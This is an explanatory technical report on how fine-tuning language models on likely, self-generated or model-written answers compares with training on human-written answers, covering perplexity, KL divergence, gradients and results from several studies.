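# Why language models learn differently from fine-tuning text in their own output distribution

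## Text a model finds likely and text it wrote itself

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Developers adapt a finished model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on prompts paired with answers so that it gives those answers a higher probability. People used to write most of the answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), answers from stronger models have largely replaced them. The answers can also come from the model being trained, and these often improve it more than correct answers written by people. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) attributes this partly to what it calls familiarity, meaning that a model already gives a high probability to answers that it or another language model wrote.

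Testing that explanation requires distinguishing three properties of a training text: whether the model assigns it high probability, whether the model generated it, and whether the model generated it with its current weights.

### Probability, sampling and perplexity

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position it outputs one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product of the next-token probabilities:

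$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. To generate text, a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities for that token, appends it, and repeats. Most programs can change the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 99.0, 1.0 and 0.01 percent, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 70, 22 and 7 percent.

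Perplexity condenses the probability of a response into one figure that does not grow with its length:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a response to which the model assigns probability 1. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to an even choice among five tokens at every step.

Suppose a question asks for the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0), and each word of the answer counts as one token. If a model gives the words of "The distance is 17" the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.11. Their average is 0.28, and the perplexity is $e^{0.28}$, or 1.33. A person who pictured a triangle might write "The hypotenuse is 17", which is just as correct. If the model gives "hypotenuse" a probability of 0.02 and the other words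 the same probabilities as before, that one word raises the average to 1.20 and the perplexity to 3.33.

Real answers are uneven in the same way. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, computed the perplexity of each token, which is one divided by the token's probability. Most tokens in human-written reference solutions to programming and mathematics problems were already predictable to the model. Only about 20 to 24 percent had a perplexity above 2.5, which means a probability below 0.4.

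### Fine-tuning, forgetting and KL divergence

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies a target response for each prompt and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms computed above. Only response tokens count towards the loss. It is 1.13 for "The distance is 17" and 4.82 for "The hypotenuse is 17". Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a response with low perplexity has a low average loss before training begins.

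Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, which researchers call forgetting or catastrophic forgetting. They measure it in different ways. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, across tasks outside the training set, including two tests of safety behaviour. Wu and colleagues divide each change in accuracy by the model's starting accuracy. A fall from 40 to 30 percent correct is 10 points on the first measure and 25 percent on the second, so figures from the two papers cannot be compared directly.

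A further measure compares whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it depends on their order. If $P$ gives two answers probabilities of 50 percent each and $Q$ gives them 99 and 1 percent, then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is 0.64. The first is larger because half the samples from $P$ are the answer to which $Q$ gives a probability of only 1 percent.

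Fine-tuning can minimise the KL divergence in either direction. Let $\pi^*$ be the distribution that training aims at and $\pi_\theta$ the model. The SFT loss, averaged over target responses, equals the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, plus the entropy of $\pi^*$, which does not depend on the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples responses, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes those more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the initial model $\pi_0$. Chen and colleagues explain that maximising reward minus this penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and $r$ is the reward.

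In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues used a reward of 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one, and a $\beta$ of 0.05. The exponential in the target $\pi^*$ then multiplies the weight of every correct response by $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Unless the initial model almost never answers correctly, $\pi^*$ is in effect that model with its wrong answers removed. Sampling from the initial model at temperature 1 and discarding the wrong answers gives data from practically the same distribution. So SFT on a model's own correct answers and RL with a correctness reward have nearly the same target. They differ in the direction of the divergence and in their samples, which come from a fixed dataset in SFT and from the changing model in RL.

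When a model is fine-tuned on its own samples with the wrong answers removed, the training signal comes entirely from the removal. If a share $q$ of the samples is correct, the forward KL between the filtered distribution and the model is exactly $\ln(1/q)$, which is 0.22 nats for a model that is right 80 percent of the time and 2.3 nats for one that is right 10 percent of the time. Without a filter, the divergence is zero, and training on the model's own samples at temperature 1 teaches it nothing on average.

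### Where target responses come from

The experiments on this subject use six kinds of target response.

- Human-written answers come with the dataset. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, they average about 129 tokens in the data of Ren and colleagues, against 180 for GPT-4's answers, so the two differ in length as well as wording.
- Answers from another model. Ren and colleagues put the mathematics questions to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without showing them the reference solutions. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to write answers for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.
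- Self-generated answers are samples from the model that will train on them, usually after a check for correctness. Wu and colleagues drew, for example, 32 samples per question at temperature 0.7. Ren and colleagues allowed five attempts and dropped the question if all five failed, which tilts the data towards questions that the model could already answer.
- Self-rephrased answers are reference answers that the model has rewritten in its own words. This is cheap: with Llama 3 8B, Wu and colleagues needed about half an hour of computing on a graphics processor for each of two datasets, against 17 hours and at least two days for self-generated answers. It is also fragile. When Ren and colleagues had Mistral 7B rewrite reference solutions, 91 percent of the rewrites on commonsense questions ended in the right answer, but only 24 percent on algebra.
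- A minimal correction starts from the model's own attempt. If the attempt is wrong, a stronger model repairs it with as few changes as possible. Ren and colleagues gave this job to GPT-4 and report that its repairs were often still wrong.
- On-policy responses are samples from the model as it stands at that moment in training.

Usage of "on-policy" varies. In the strict sense, which Lambert traces to reinforcement learning, the current model must have produced the data. Researchers who train models on human preferences often also call data on-policy if the same model produced it before that stage of training began. This report uses the strict sense, which is the only one that distinguishes on-policy data from self-generated data.

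### How the three properties come apart

Answers from language models usually have lower perplexity than human ones, but not always. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers to GSM8K questions, and for each question they kept the version with the higher perplexity under Mistral 7B. These versions had an average perplexity of 5.58, compared with 4.54 for the human solutions, so the human text was more likely under Mistral 7B. The lower-perplexity versions averaged 2.20, although their content was meant to be the same.

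A text's likelihood also depends on which model is measuring it. Under Mistral 7B, minimal corrections of Mistral's own attempts had an average perplexity of 2.47, compared with 3.51 for corrections of attempts by Llama 2 13B. Under Llama 2, the order was reversed, with 2.75 for corrections of its own attempts and 3.32 for corrections of Mistral's. So authorship affects likelihood even after GPT-4 has edited the text.

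A model can assign low probability to text it wrote itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue thousands of web documents, then measured the perplexity of the continuations under the same model. Text sampled at temperature 1 was less likely than the human original. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability but together are sampled often enough to matter, and one odd token makes a poor context for the next. Beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, instead produced loops of repeated phrases that were far more likely than human text. Raising the temperature makes unlikely samples more common. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 makes the model draw the 1 percent token about seven times as often, and each such draw counts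 as a token with a perplexity of 100.

GPT-2 is an old model, and there are far more ways to continue a web page than to answer a mathematics question. The filtered answers that Wu and colleagues drew from Llama 3 8B had average perplexities of only 1.16 in programming and 1.34 in mathematics. Still, the sampling procedure strongly affects perplexity, and *Mirostat* (2020) describes a sampler that holds the perplexity of generated text at a value the user chooses.

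Low perplexity is not a sign of quality either. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for answers that are as repetitive and redundant as possible. The resulting answers had lower perplexity than GPT-4's ordinary ones. Perplexity reflects fluency and style much more than meaning, and repetition lowers it because a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs.

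The probability a model assigns to a text depends on the prompt as well as on who wrote the text. Suppose a model answers an English question under the system prompt "Reply in French", and a developer then trains it on the same question and answer without the system prompt. The model wrote every word, but without the instruction the first French word may have a probability of one in a thousand. Self-rephrased answers have a milder mismatch, because the model writes them with the reference answer in its prompt and trains on them without it. That may be why their token perplexity keeps some of the unevenness found in human text. In a mathematics answer that Wu and colleagues examined, the variance of token perplexity over the first 20 tokens was 2.31 for the rephrased version, 2.04 for the human one and 0.04 for a self-generated one. This is only one answer, but the averages over the dataset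 are also higher for rephrased mathematics answers (2.11) than for self-generated ones (1.34).

Self-generated data stops being on-policy once the model that wrote it is updated. Chen and colleagues compared three schedules: sampling once from the initial model, sampling again at the start of every pass through the prompts, and sampling at every training step, as RL does. Under the first schedule, the data is on-policy only until the first update, and after that it may contain phrasings and detours that the model no longer produces. These old responses don't necessarily become unlikely, because SFT raises the probability of the responses it trains on. A response's perplexity can therefore fall even though the response was sampled from an earlier version of the model.

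### The claim in three parts

Ren and colleagues hypothesized that a language model performs better when it trains on familiar data. They also reported that training on answers from language models helps a model keep its abilities on other reasoning tasks. Whether the model also learns faster is a separate question, so performance, retention of other abilities, and learning speed should each be measured separately.

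Better results on the trained task mean higher accuracy on new questions of the same type after training. Most studies measure this, typically after a fixed number of examples or passes through the data.

A model learns faster if it reaches a given accuracy with fewer examples or fewer training steps. Comparing models at a single stopping point cannot show this, because the model that is ahead may have learned quickly and levelled off, or may be approaching a higher final accuracy at the same rate. Showing it requires measuring accuracy at several points during training and deciding whether to count the hours spent generating and checking the answers.

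Forgetting here means losing accuracy on tasks other than the trained one. A fair comparison of forgetting uses models that have improved equally on the trained task, because a model that has hardly changed will have forgotten hardly anything.

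## Accuracy on the trained task with model-written and human-written answers

Ren and colleagues studied this question in 2024 with two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned each model on one task at a time, using 1,000 examples from GSM8K, from the algebra part of MATH (competition problems) or from ECQA (multiple-choice commonsense questions with human-written reasoning). Two programming tasks had less data, with 374 training problems for MBPP and 82 for HumanEval. All runs used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

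Both models scored higher on all five tasks after training on GPT-4's answers than after training on human answers. The table shows the percentage of new questions Mistral answered correctly after training on each of several kinds of answer for the same task.

| Answers used for training | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.3 | 18.5 | 50.4 |
| Human-written | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 |
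| GPT-4 | 59.7 | 30.2 | 72.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 | 27.7 | 71.4 |
| Mistral's own, correct ones only | 44.9 | 25.7 | 58.6 |
| Human answers reworded by Mistral | 51.0 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| Mistral's attempts, minimally corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2 | 31.4 | 69.9 |

Each task had between 752 and 1,314 test questions, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Training on the human solutions therefore had almost no measurable effect on Mistral's accuracy in mathematics, while training on GPT-4's solutions added 18 points on GSM8K and 12 on algebra. On ECQA, the human answers added 18 points, and GPT-4's added only four points more than that.

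The effect was much smaller for Llama 2. It scored 6.4 points higher on GSM8K and 2.4 points higher on algebra when trained on GPT-4's answers than when trained on human answers. On MBPP the difference was one problem out of 500.

### Effects on tasks outside the training set

Ren and colleagues also tested the trained models on the other tasks. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.3 to 25.8 percent after training on human ECQA rationales, but rose to 46.2 percent when it was trained instead on GPT-4's rationales for the same questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 35.0 to 13.2 percent with the human rationales and rose to 37.9 percent with GPT-4's. Although algebra and GSM8K are both school mathematics, training on human algebra solutions lowered Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 41.3 to 26.4 percent, while training on GPT-4's solutions raised it to 55.3 percent.

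The brevity of the human ECQA rationales may explain part of the drop in GSM8K accuracy, but not all of it. They average 74 tokens against 177 for GPT-4's, and a model that has learned to answer briefly may skip steps that a mathematics problem needs. Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4 expand the human rationales into detailed steps while keeping as much of the wording as possible. The expanded answers averaged 323 tokens and were slightly more predictable to Llama 2 than GPT-4's own. After training on them, Llama 2 still fell to 13.5 percent on GSM8K.

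Training on model-written text also did not always protect other abilities. Llama 2 scored 36.0 percent on GSM8K after training on human-written algebra solutions, 35.0 percent after training on GPT-4's solutions and 31.7 percent after training on Claude's.

### Detail, length and format

Model-written answers were usually thought to work better as training data because they spell out more steps. Ren and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-4 write longer answers. On algebra, the extra detail did not help and may have hurt. Mistral reached 30.2 percent accuracy after training on GPT-4's ordinary answers (329 tokens on average). It reached 23.9 percent with answers from a prompt that asked for a step-by-step solution (452 tokens), and 22.3 percent with human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded in detail (484 tokens).

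Human and model answers differ greatly in length in many datasets. In the data of *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), model-written responses were on average three times as long as human ones, so either length or authorship could explain a difference in accuracy after training on the two. Length is less of a confound in the MBPP results of Ren and colleagues. Human programs averaged 72 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 79, and Mistral scored 27.6 percent after training on the human programs and 35.4 percent after training on GPT-4's. Llama 2's attempts at the same problems averaged only 55 tokens after GPT-4 corrected them, and Mistral scored 36.4 percent after training on those.

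Format is harder to rule out, and may account for part of the apparent difference between human and machine wording. Every answer gave its result after the same phrase, which the scoring script looked for, so the ending gave no author an advantage. But a human GSM8K solution that Ren and colleagues reproduce repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets, added to the dataset for use with a calculator, and one human algebra solution joins two alternative methods with the word "OR". A chat model rarely writes either of these, and imitating them doesn't make it better at mathematics.

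### Paraphrases with the same content

To vary only the wording, Ren and colleagues trained models separately on lower-perplexity (more predictable) and higher-perplexity versions of GPT-4's answers. On algebra, Mistral reached 30.3 percent accuracy with the more predictable versions and 23.1 percent with the less predictable ones. On GSM8K, it reached 60.0 and 54.7 percent. They did the same with Claude's answers and with Llama 2. The more predictable versions gave higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, although the smallest difference was 0.1 points. A paraphrase can lose a step or introduce an error, which would lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to wording.

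The GSM8K results also show that predictability can explain only part of the gap. Mistral assigned the less predictable paraphrases of GPT-4's answers even lower probability than the human solutions, yet it scored 11 points higher when trained on them. GPT-4's original answers had led the human ones by roughly 16 points, so making the wording less predictable removed only about 5. The other 11 must come from something else in GPT-4's solutions, such as their structure or choice of steps. On algebra, the paraphrases removed about 7 of the 10 points, even though they were still somewhat more predictable than the human text.

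### Training on the model's own answers

GPT-4 is much better at math than Mistral, and the largest gains in the table come from training on answers that GPT-4 wrote or corrected. Training on its own correct answers brought Mistral to 44.9 percent on GSM8K, which is within sampling error of the result for human answers and 15 points below the result for GPT-4's answers. Mistral's own answers contain only solutions that it could already produce. When Ren and colleagues added human answers for the questions that Mistral had failed, accuracy rose to 49.1 percent on GSM8K but fell from 25.7 to 22.7 percent on algebra.

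On ECQA, Mistral scored 9 points lower when trained on its own answers than when trained on human ones. Ren and colleagues read the data and found many answers that named the correct option without sound reasoning. This happens easily with multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing blindly among five options has a 67 percent chance of picking the correct one at least once in five attempts. Checking the final answer is a much stricter test in mathematics, where a guess is rarely right.

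Ren and colleagues got better results by having Mistral rewrite the human solutions in its own style, with two of its own correct answers as examples. Training on the rewrites brought Mistral to 51.0 percent on GSM8K, 7.6 points higher than training on the original solutions, even though about a quarter of the rewrites failed the correctness check and were dropped. No stronger model was used, so this is the study's best evidence that a model benefits from its own wording. On algebra, only about 240 rewrites passed the check. Mistral scored 19.6 percent after training on them and 17.4 percent after training on the human solutions to the same questions, a difference too small to be conclusive.

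When trained on its own attempts with minimal corrections by GPT-4, Mistral came close to the GPT-4 result on GSM8K and slightly exceeded it on algebra. Unlike the set of Mistral's own correct answers, the corrected set covers questions that Mistral got wrong and includes GPT-4's knowledge of how to solve them. Together, these two differences added 11 points on GSM8K. It made little difference whether GPT-4 corrected a model's own attempts or the other model's. Across five tasks and two models, training on corrections of the model's own attempts did better in six of ten comparisons.

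### A larger test of self-written solutions

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the model's own answers with supplied ones on about 48,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions. The model to be trained attempted each problem ten times, and they kept one correct attempt if it produced any. If all ten failed, they showed the model the supplied solution and told it to solve the problem in its own way. They used the supplied solution only if that failed too, which happened for 16 percent of problems with Qwen2.5-Math 7B.

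| Average accuracy on five mathematics tests (%) | Before training | Supplied solutions | Mostly self-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.7 | 23.2 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15.4 | 11.4 | 19.1 |

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the solutions supplied with the dataset made it worse at mathematics than it had been before, while fine-tuning it on its own solutions made it better. Zhao and colleagues call the supplied solutions expert demonstrations, but these were not necessarily written by humans, so the experiment is not strictly a comparison with human text.

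Changing the training loss raised accuracy even more than changing the answers. Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, so unlikely tokens count for little. This is a milder version of leaving them out altogether, which some researchers do to limit forgetting. With this loss, Qwen2.5-Math reached 36.6 percent when trained on the supplied solutions and 42.0 percent when trained on the mostly self-written ones. Reweighting tokens should not have helped so much if the content of the supplied solutions was the problem, so the result suggests that a minority of unlikely tokens caused much of the damage.

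One result from the same experiments fits the likelihood explanation less well. On the harder problems, the answers that the model wrote with the solution in view were only slightly more probable than the supplied ones, with an average log-probability per response of −259 against −281. On the problems that the model could solve alone, the difference was much larger, at −83 against −184. Yet with dynamic fine-tuning, replacing only the answers to the harder problems raised accuracy from 36.6 to 38.4 percent, nearly as much as replacing only the answers to the easier ones, which raised it to 38.8 percent.

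### Choosing the most probable answer

If predictable answers train a model better, a developer can collect candidate answers to each question, keep the one with the highest probability under that model, and train on it with ordinary SFT. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) calls this method GRAPE.

The test used about 80,800 questions in programming, mathematics and logic. Six models supplied around ten additional answers per question, and a check removed those with wrong results. The comparison sets were the dataset's original answers, answers from the strongest of the six models (Llama 3.1 405B), and a random selection of answers three times as large.

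| Average accuracy after training (%) | Original answers | Llama 3.1 405B's answers | Three times as many random answers | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE scored highest for every model, and answers from the strongest author did not reliably beat the original answers. The Qwen average for the original answers may be unreliable, because two of its nine scores are identical to those in the Llama 3.2 3B row, which looks like a copying error. Without the benchmark those two scores come from, GRAPE's lead over the original answers for Qwen shrinks from 11.6 to 7.4 points.

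In a second test, Zhang, Dai and Peng selected from existing answers to 350,000 prompts in the training data of two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 after training on the most probable answers and 32.8 after training on randomly chosen ones. It averaged 30.8 after training on a third set, which the results table labels "Highest" but which appears, from the description of the baselines, to be the least probable answers. The three sets ranked in the same order for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

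These experiments hold the questions constant, and the first also checks the answers for correctness. But the answers come from different authors, and the most probable ones might come more often from authors who explain well. Sampling all the candidate answers from one model rules this out. Zhang, Dai and Peng drew ten answers per prompt from Qwen2.5 72B and trained Mistral 7B on the most probable ones. Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, was 33.1 percent, compared with 24.3 percent when it was trained on an existing set of answers from the same Qwen model.

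In *The Signal is in the Steps*, Just, Ko and Jia (2025) did a similar test in mathematics using only correct solutions. They divided each source's solutions into thirds by average log-probability per token under Qwen2.5 7B, the model to be trained. With solutions from Qwen2.5 72B, accuracy was 29.2 percent after training on the least probable third, 33.8 on the middle third and 36.8 on the most probable. The untrained model scored 35.3, so training on either of the two less probable thirds lowered its accuracy, even though the final answers were correct. Solutions from another model, QwQ 32B, gave the same order. If the thirds contained different questions, the most probable third may have had easier ones, which could explain some of the difference. Just and colleagues also found that the advantage of more probable solutions does not hold when the candidates are long solutions from several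 sources.

GRAPE selects probable text from other models, but Zhang, Dai and Peng warn against using text from the model itself. They fine-tuned a base model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 percent this way, compared with 36.8 percent when trained on the original answers, and the two other models they tested each lost between 4 and 6 points. They attribute the drop to a loss of diversity. Unlike in the experiment on Mistral's own answers, the solutions came from a fine-tuned version of the model rather than the model that was then trained on them.

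### The skill of the author

Researchers usually call the model that writes the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. With newer models, they mostly compare teachers with each other and leave out human answers. Their results show that a teacher's skill is a poor predictor of how well its answers train a student.

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eleven teacher models write long solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five student models on each set. Teachers that scored higher did not always produce students that scored higher. Qwen2.5 7B reached 47.3 percent after training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 91.1 percent. It reached 52.0 percent with solutions from Qwen3 8B, which scored only 82.5 percent, and 40.7 percent with solutions from GPT-OSS 120B, which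 scored 88.3 percent. Llama 3.1 8B did equally well with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The most predictable solutions were not the best for training either.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a sharper reversal, in which the strongest of the teachers that answered identical prompts produced the weakest student. That teacher, Kimi K3, scored 27.0 on the CL-bench benchmark, and its student scored 19.7. A teacher from the middle of the ranking produced the best student, which scored 22.8. The students' reasoning closely matched their teachers' in length, but Kimi K3's student seems to have picked up the length without the ability. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) recommends choosing a teacher by its language alone. Each candidate rephrases a sample of the questions, and the teachers whose versions are most predictable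 to the student train it best.

Even a weak model can write useful training answers when the content comes from elsewhere. In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025), Qwen2.5 1.5B rewrote solutions to olympiad problems, and DeepSeek-Math 7B trained on the rewrites. After training, DeepSeek-Math did better than it had before and better than the small Qwen model. The mathematical ideas came from the original solutions, and the experiment does not show that rewriting them was necessary.

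GPT-4's skill is still relevant to the results of Ren and colleagues, because GPT-4 could supply correct answers to many of the questions Mistral failed. The newer comparisons show only that additional skill stops helping, or is outweighed by other differences, once all the teachers can solve most of the problems.

The choice of teacher also matters less when the model has little left to learn. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Ren's group, compared answers from several models and prompts on tasks ranging from mathematics to law. When Qwen2.5 7B trained on API-Bank, a test of using software tools, its accuracy ranged from 33.9 to 45.7 percent depending on how the answers were produced. On GSM8K and algebra, the best and worst sets of answers led to accuracies less than 2 percent apart. The differences almost vanished on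 tasks where training on 1,000 examples gave hardly better results than training on 100. The 16-point gap on GSM8K in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about a newer model that already does well on such problems.

### When human answers do better

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Regurgitative Training*, reached the opposite conclusion from Ren and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to translate German into English with 5,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings. The target translations came from people, GPT-3.5 itself, GPT-4 or Llama 2. Human translations clearly improved the model, GPT-4's improved it slightly, GPT-3.5's own made no significant difference, and Llama 2's made it worse. With 100,000 sentences, training on human translations again worked much better than training on GPT-3.5's own.

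The scoring method and the lack of filtering explain much of the disagreement. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Training on the work of the parliament's translators teaches a model their vocabulary and phrasing, which raises its BLEU score even where its earlier translation was just as accurate. A mathematics test is scored only on the final number, so wording doesn't affect the result. The model-written translations were also unfiltered. Training on its own unfiltered samples teaches a model nothing on average, so the theory predicts the flat result for GPT-3.5's own translations.

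Zhang, Qiao and colleagues offer errors and a lack of variety in the models' translations as explanations. Llama 2's translations had about 28,000 content words that matched neither a word in the human translation nor a synonym of one, compared with about 22,000 for each GPT model. The human translations used about 14,600 different words, and the models' used between 13,100 and 13,700. Errors fit the ranking of the three models well. Vocabulary size separates the human translations from the models', but the difference could reflect the translators' specialised style as much as a general advantage of human text.

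The researchers also ran a question-answering task in which every correct answer is a passage copied from a given text. Correct answers therefore have the same wording whether a model or a human supplies them, and the two sets of answers differ only because of errors in the model-written ones. Small networks trained on the model-written answers did worse than those trained on the human-written answers.

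Whether model-written or human-written text gives better accuracy can depend on how much of it the model is trained on. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues trained small translation models from scratch, then continued training a weak one on translations from a stronger one. For the first 190,000 sentences, it did better than a copy trained on human translations. It levelled off at around 300,000 sentences, and the copy trained on human translations overtook it.

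## How much one example changes the model, and whether learning is faster

Most of the accuracy figures in these comparisons come from a single measurement at the end of training, so they don't measure how quickly a model improved. Another approach is to calculate how much training on a single target response changes the model. A model changes less when it trains on text it already finds likely, so this result seems to favour human text.

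### The gradient of the loss

Suppose the target at some position is token $y$. The loss there is the negative logarithm of its probability $p_y$, which the softmax computes from the logits $z$:

$$L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative with respect to the logit of any token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Together these derivatives form the gradient, which equals the predicted probabilities minus a "one-hot" list with a 1 at the target and zeros elsewhere. Training moves against the gradient. It raises the target's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability.

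Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is (−0.10, 0.09, 0.01) if the most likely token is the target, and (0.90, 0.09, −0.99) if the least likely token is. A gradient step on the logits with a small step size $\eta$ raises the target's log-probability by $\eta$ times the sum of the squared entries. The increase is $0.018\eta$ for the likely token and $1.80\eta$ for the unlikely one, about 99 times as much.

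Real training changes the network's weights, which affect the logits only indirectly, and the optimiser also rescales the steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so halving every gradient leaves the steps almost unchanged. A dataset of only likely text therefore doesn't necessarily train a model proportionally more slowly, even though its gradients are smaller. When a batch mixes likely and unlikely tokens, however, the unlikely ones have the most influence on the direction of the update. Wu and colleagues found tokens with a probability below 0.4 in human-written solutions, and each of these had a target entry larger than 0.6 in its logit gradient.

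### Why unfiltered samples teach nothing on average

If the targets at a position follow a distribution $t$, the average gradient for token $j$ is $p_j - t_j$. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues derive the same expression as the gradient of the forward KL divergence in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). When the model samples the targets itself at temperature 1, $t$ equals $p$ and the average gradient is zero. In the three-token example, the most likely token is the target 90 percent of the time, and each of those updates raises its logit by 0.10 times the step size. Each of the other 10 percent of updates lowers it by 0.90 times the step size, so the changes average to zero.

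The same holds for whole responses and for the gradient with respect to the weights, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to one:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla p(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A model can therefore learn from its own text only if something makes the targets differ from its ordinary samples. A filter can remove wrong answers, or a stronger model can correct them. The model can also write answers with extra information in the prompt, then train on them with that information removed. Changing the sampling temperature also has an effect, but not always a useful one. In the three-token example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gives an average gradient of about (−0.09, 0.08, 0.01). Training on these samples makes the model more confident in the token it already preferred, whether or not that token is right.

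The cancellation holds on average over unlimited samples, but a real dataset is finite. In *On-Policy Distillation*, a report published in October 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines tested this directly. It sampled answers to general chat prompts from Qwen3 32B at temperature 1 and fine-tuned the same model on them without filtering. The model's score on IF-eval, a test of following instructions, fell at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines suggests this may happen because each batch differs slightly from the model's distribution by chance, so training on it changes the model a little. The remaining data then comes from an earlier version of the model, and the errors can accumulate.

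### What a correctness filter adds

The divergence of $\ln(1/q)$ that a correctness filter creates, where $q$ is the model's success rate, follows from how the filter changes the probabilities. It divides the probability of every correct response by $q$ and reduces that of every wrong response to zero, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{filtered} \,\|\, p) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q}\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)/q}{p(y \mid x)} = \ln\frac{1}{q} = -\ln q$$

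If a model is right 25 percent of the time and a filter keeps only its correct answers, the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the model's is 1.39 nats. This doesn't depend on how long the answers are or how many different correct ones there are. The reverse divergence is infinite, because the model gives some probability to wrong answers and the filtered distribution gives them none.

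The average gradient of the loss on the filtered samples also has a simple form:

$$-\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q}\,\nabla \ln p(y \mid x) = -\frac{\nabla q}{q} = -\nabla \ln q$$

So the first step of plain gradient descent on a model's own correct answers moves the weights in the direction that raises the logarithm of its success rate fastest. The gradients from wording choices that don't affect correctness cancel out on average, as they do in unfiltered samples. With a human-written solution they don't cancel, so the gradient raises the probability of the author's phrasing along with the author's method. The formula is exact only for the first update, because later updates use samples from an earlier version of the model.

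### Surprisal and divergence

The surprisal of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, and it equals the text's total loss before training. An answer of 160 tokens with a perplexity of 4.83 has a surprisal of $160 \times \ln 4.83$, or about 252 nats. Wu and colleagues found an average perplexity of 1.16 for Llama 3 8B's own programming answers. At that perplexity, an answer of the same length has a surprisal of about 24 nats.

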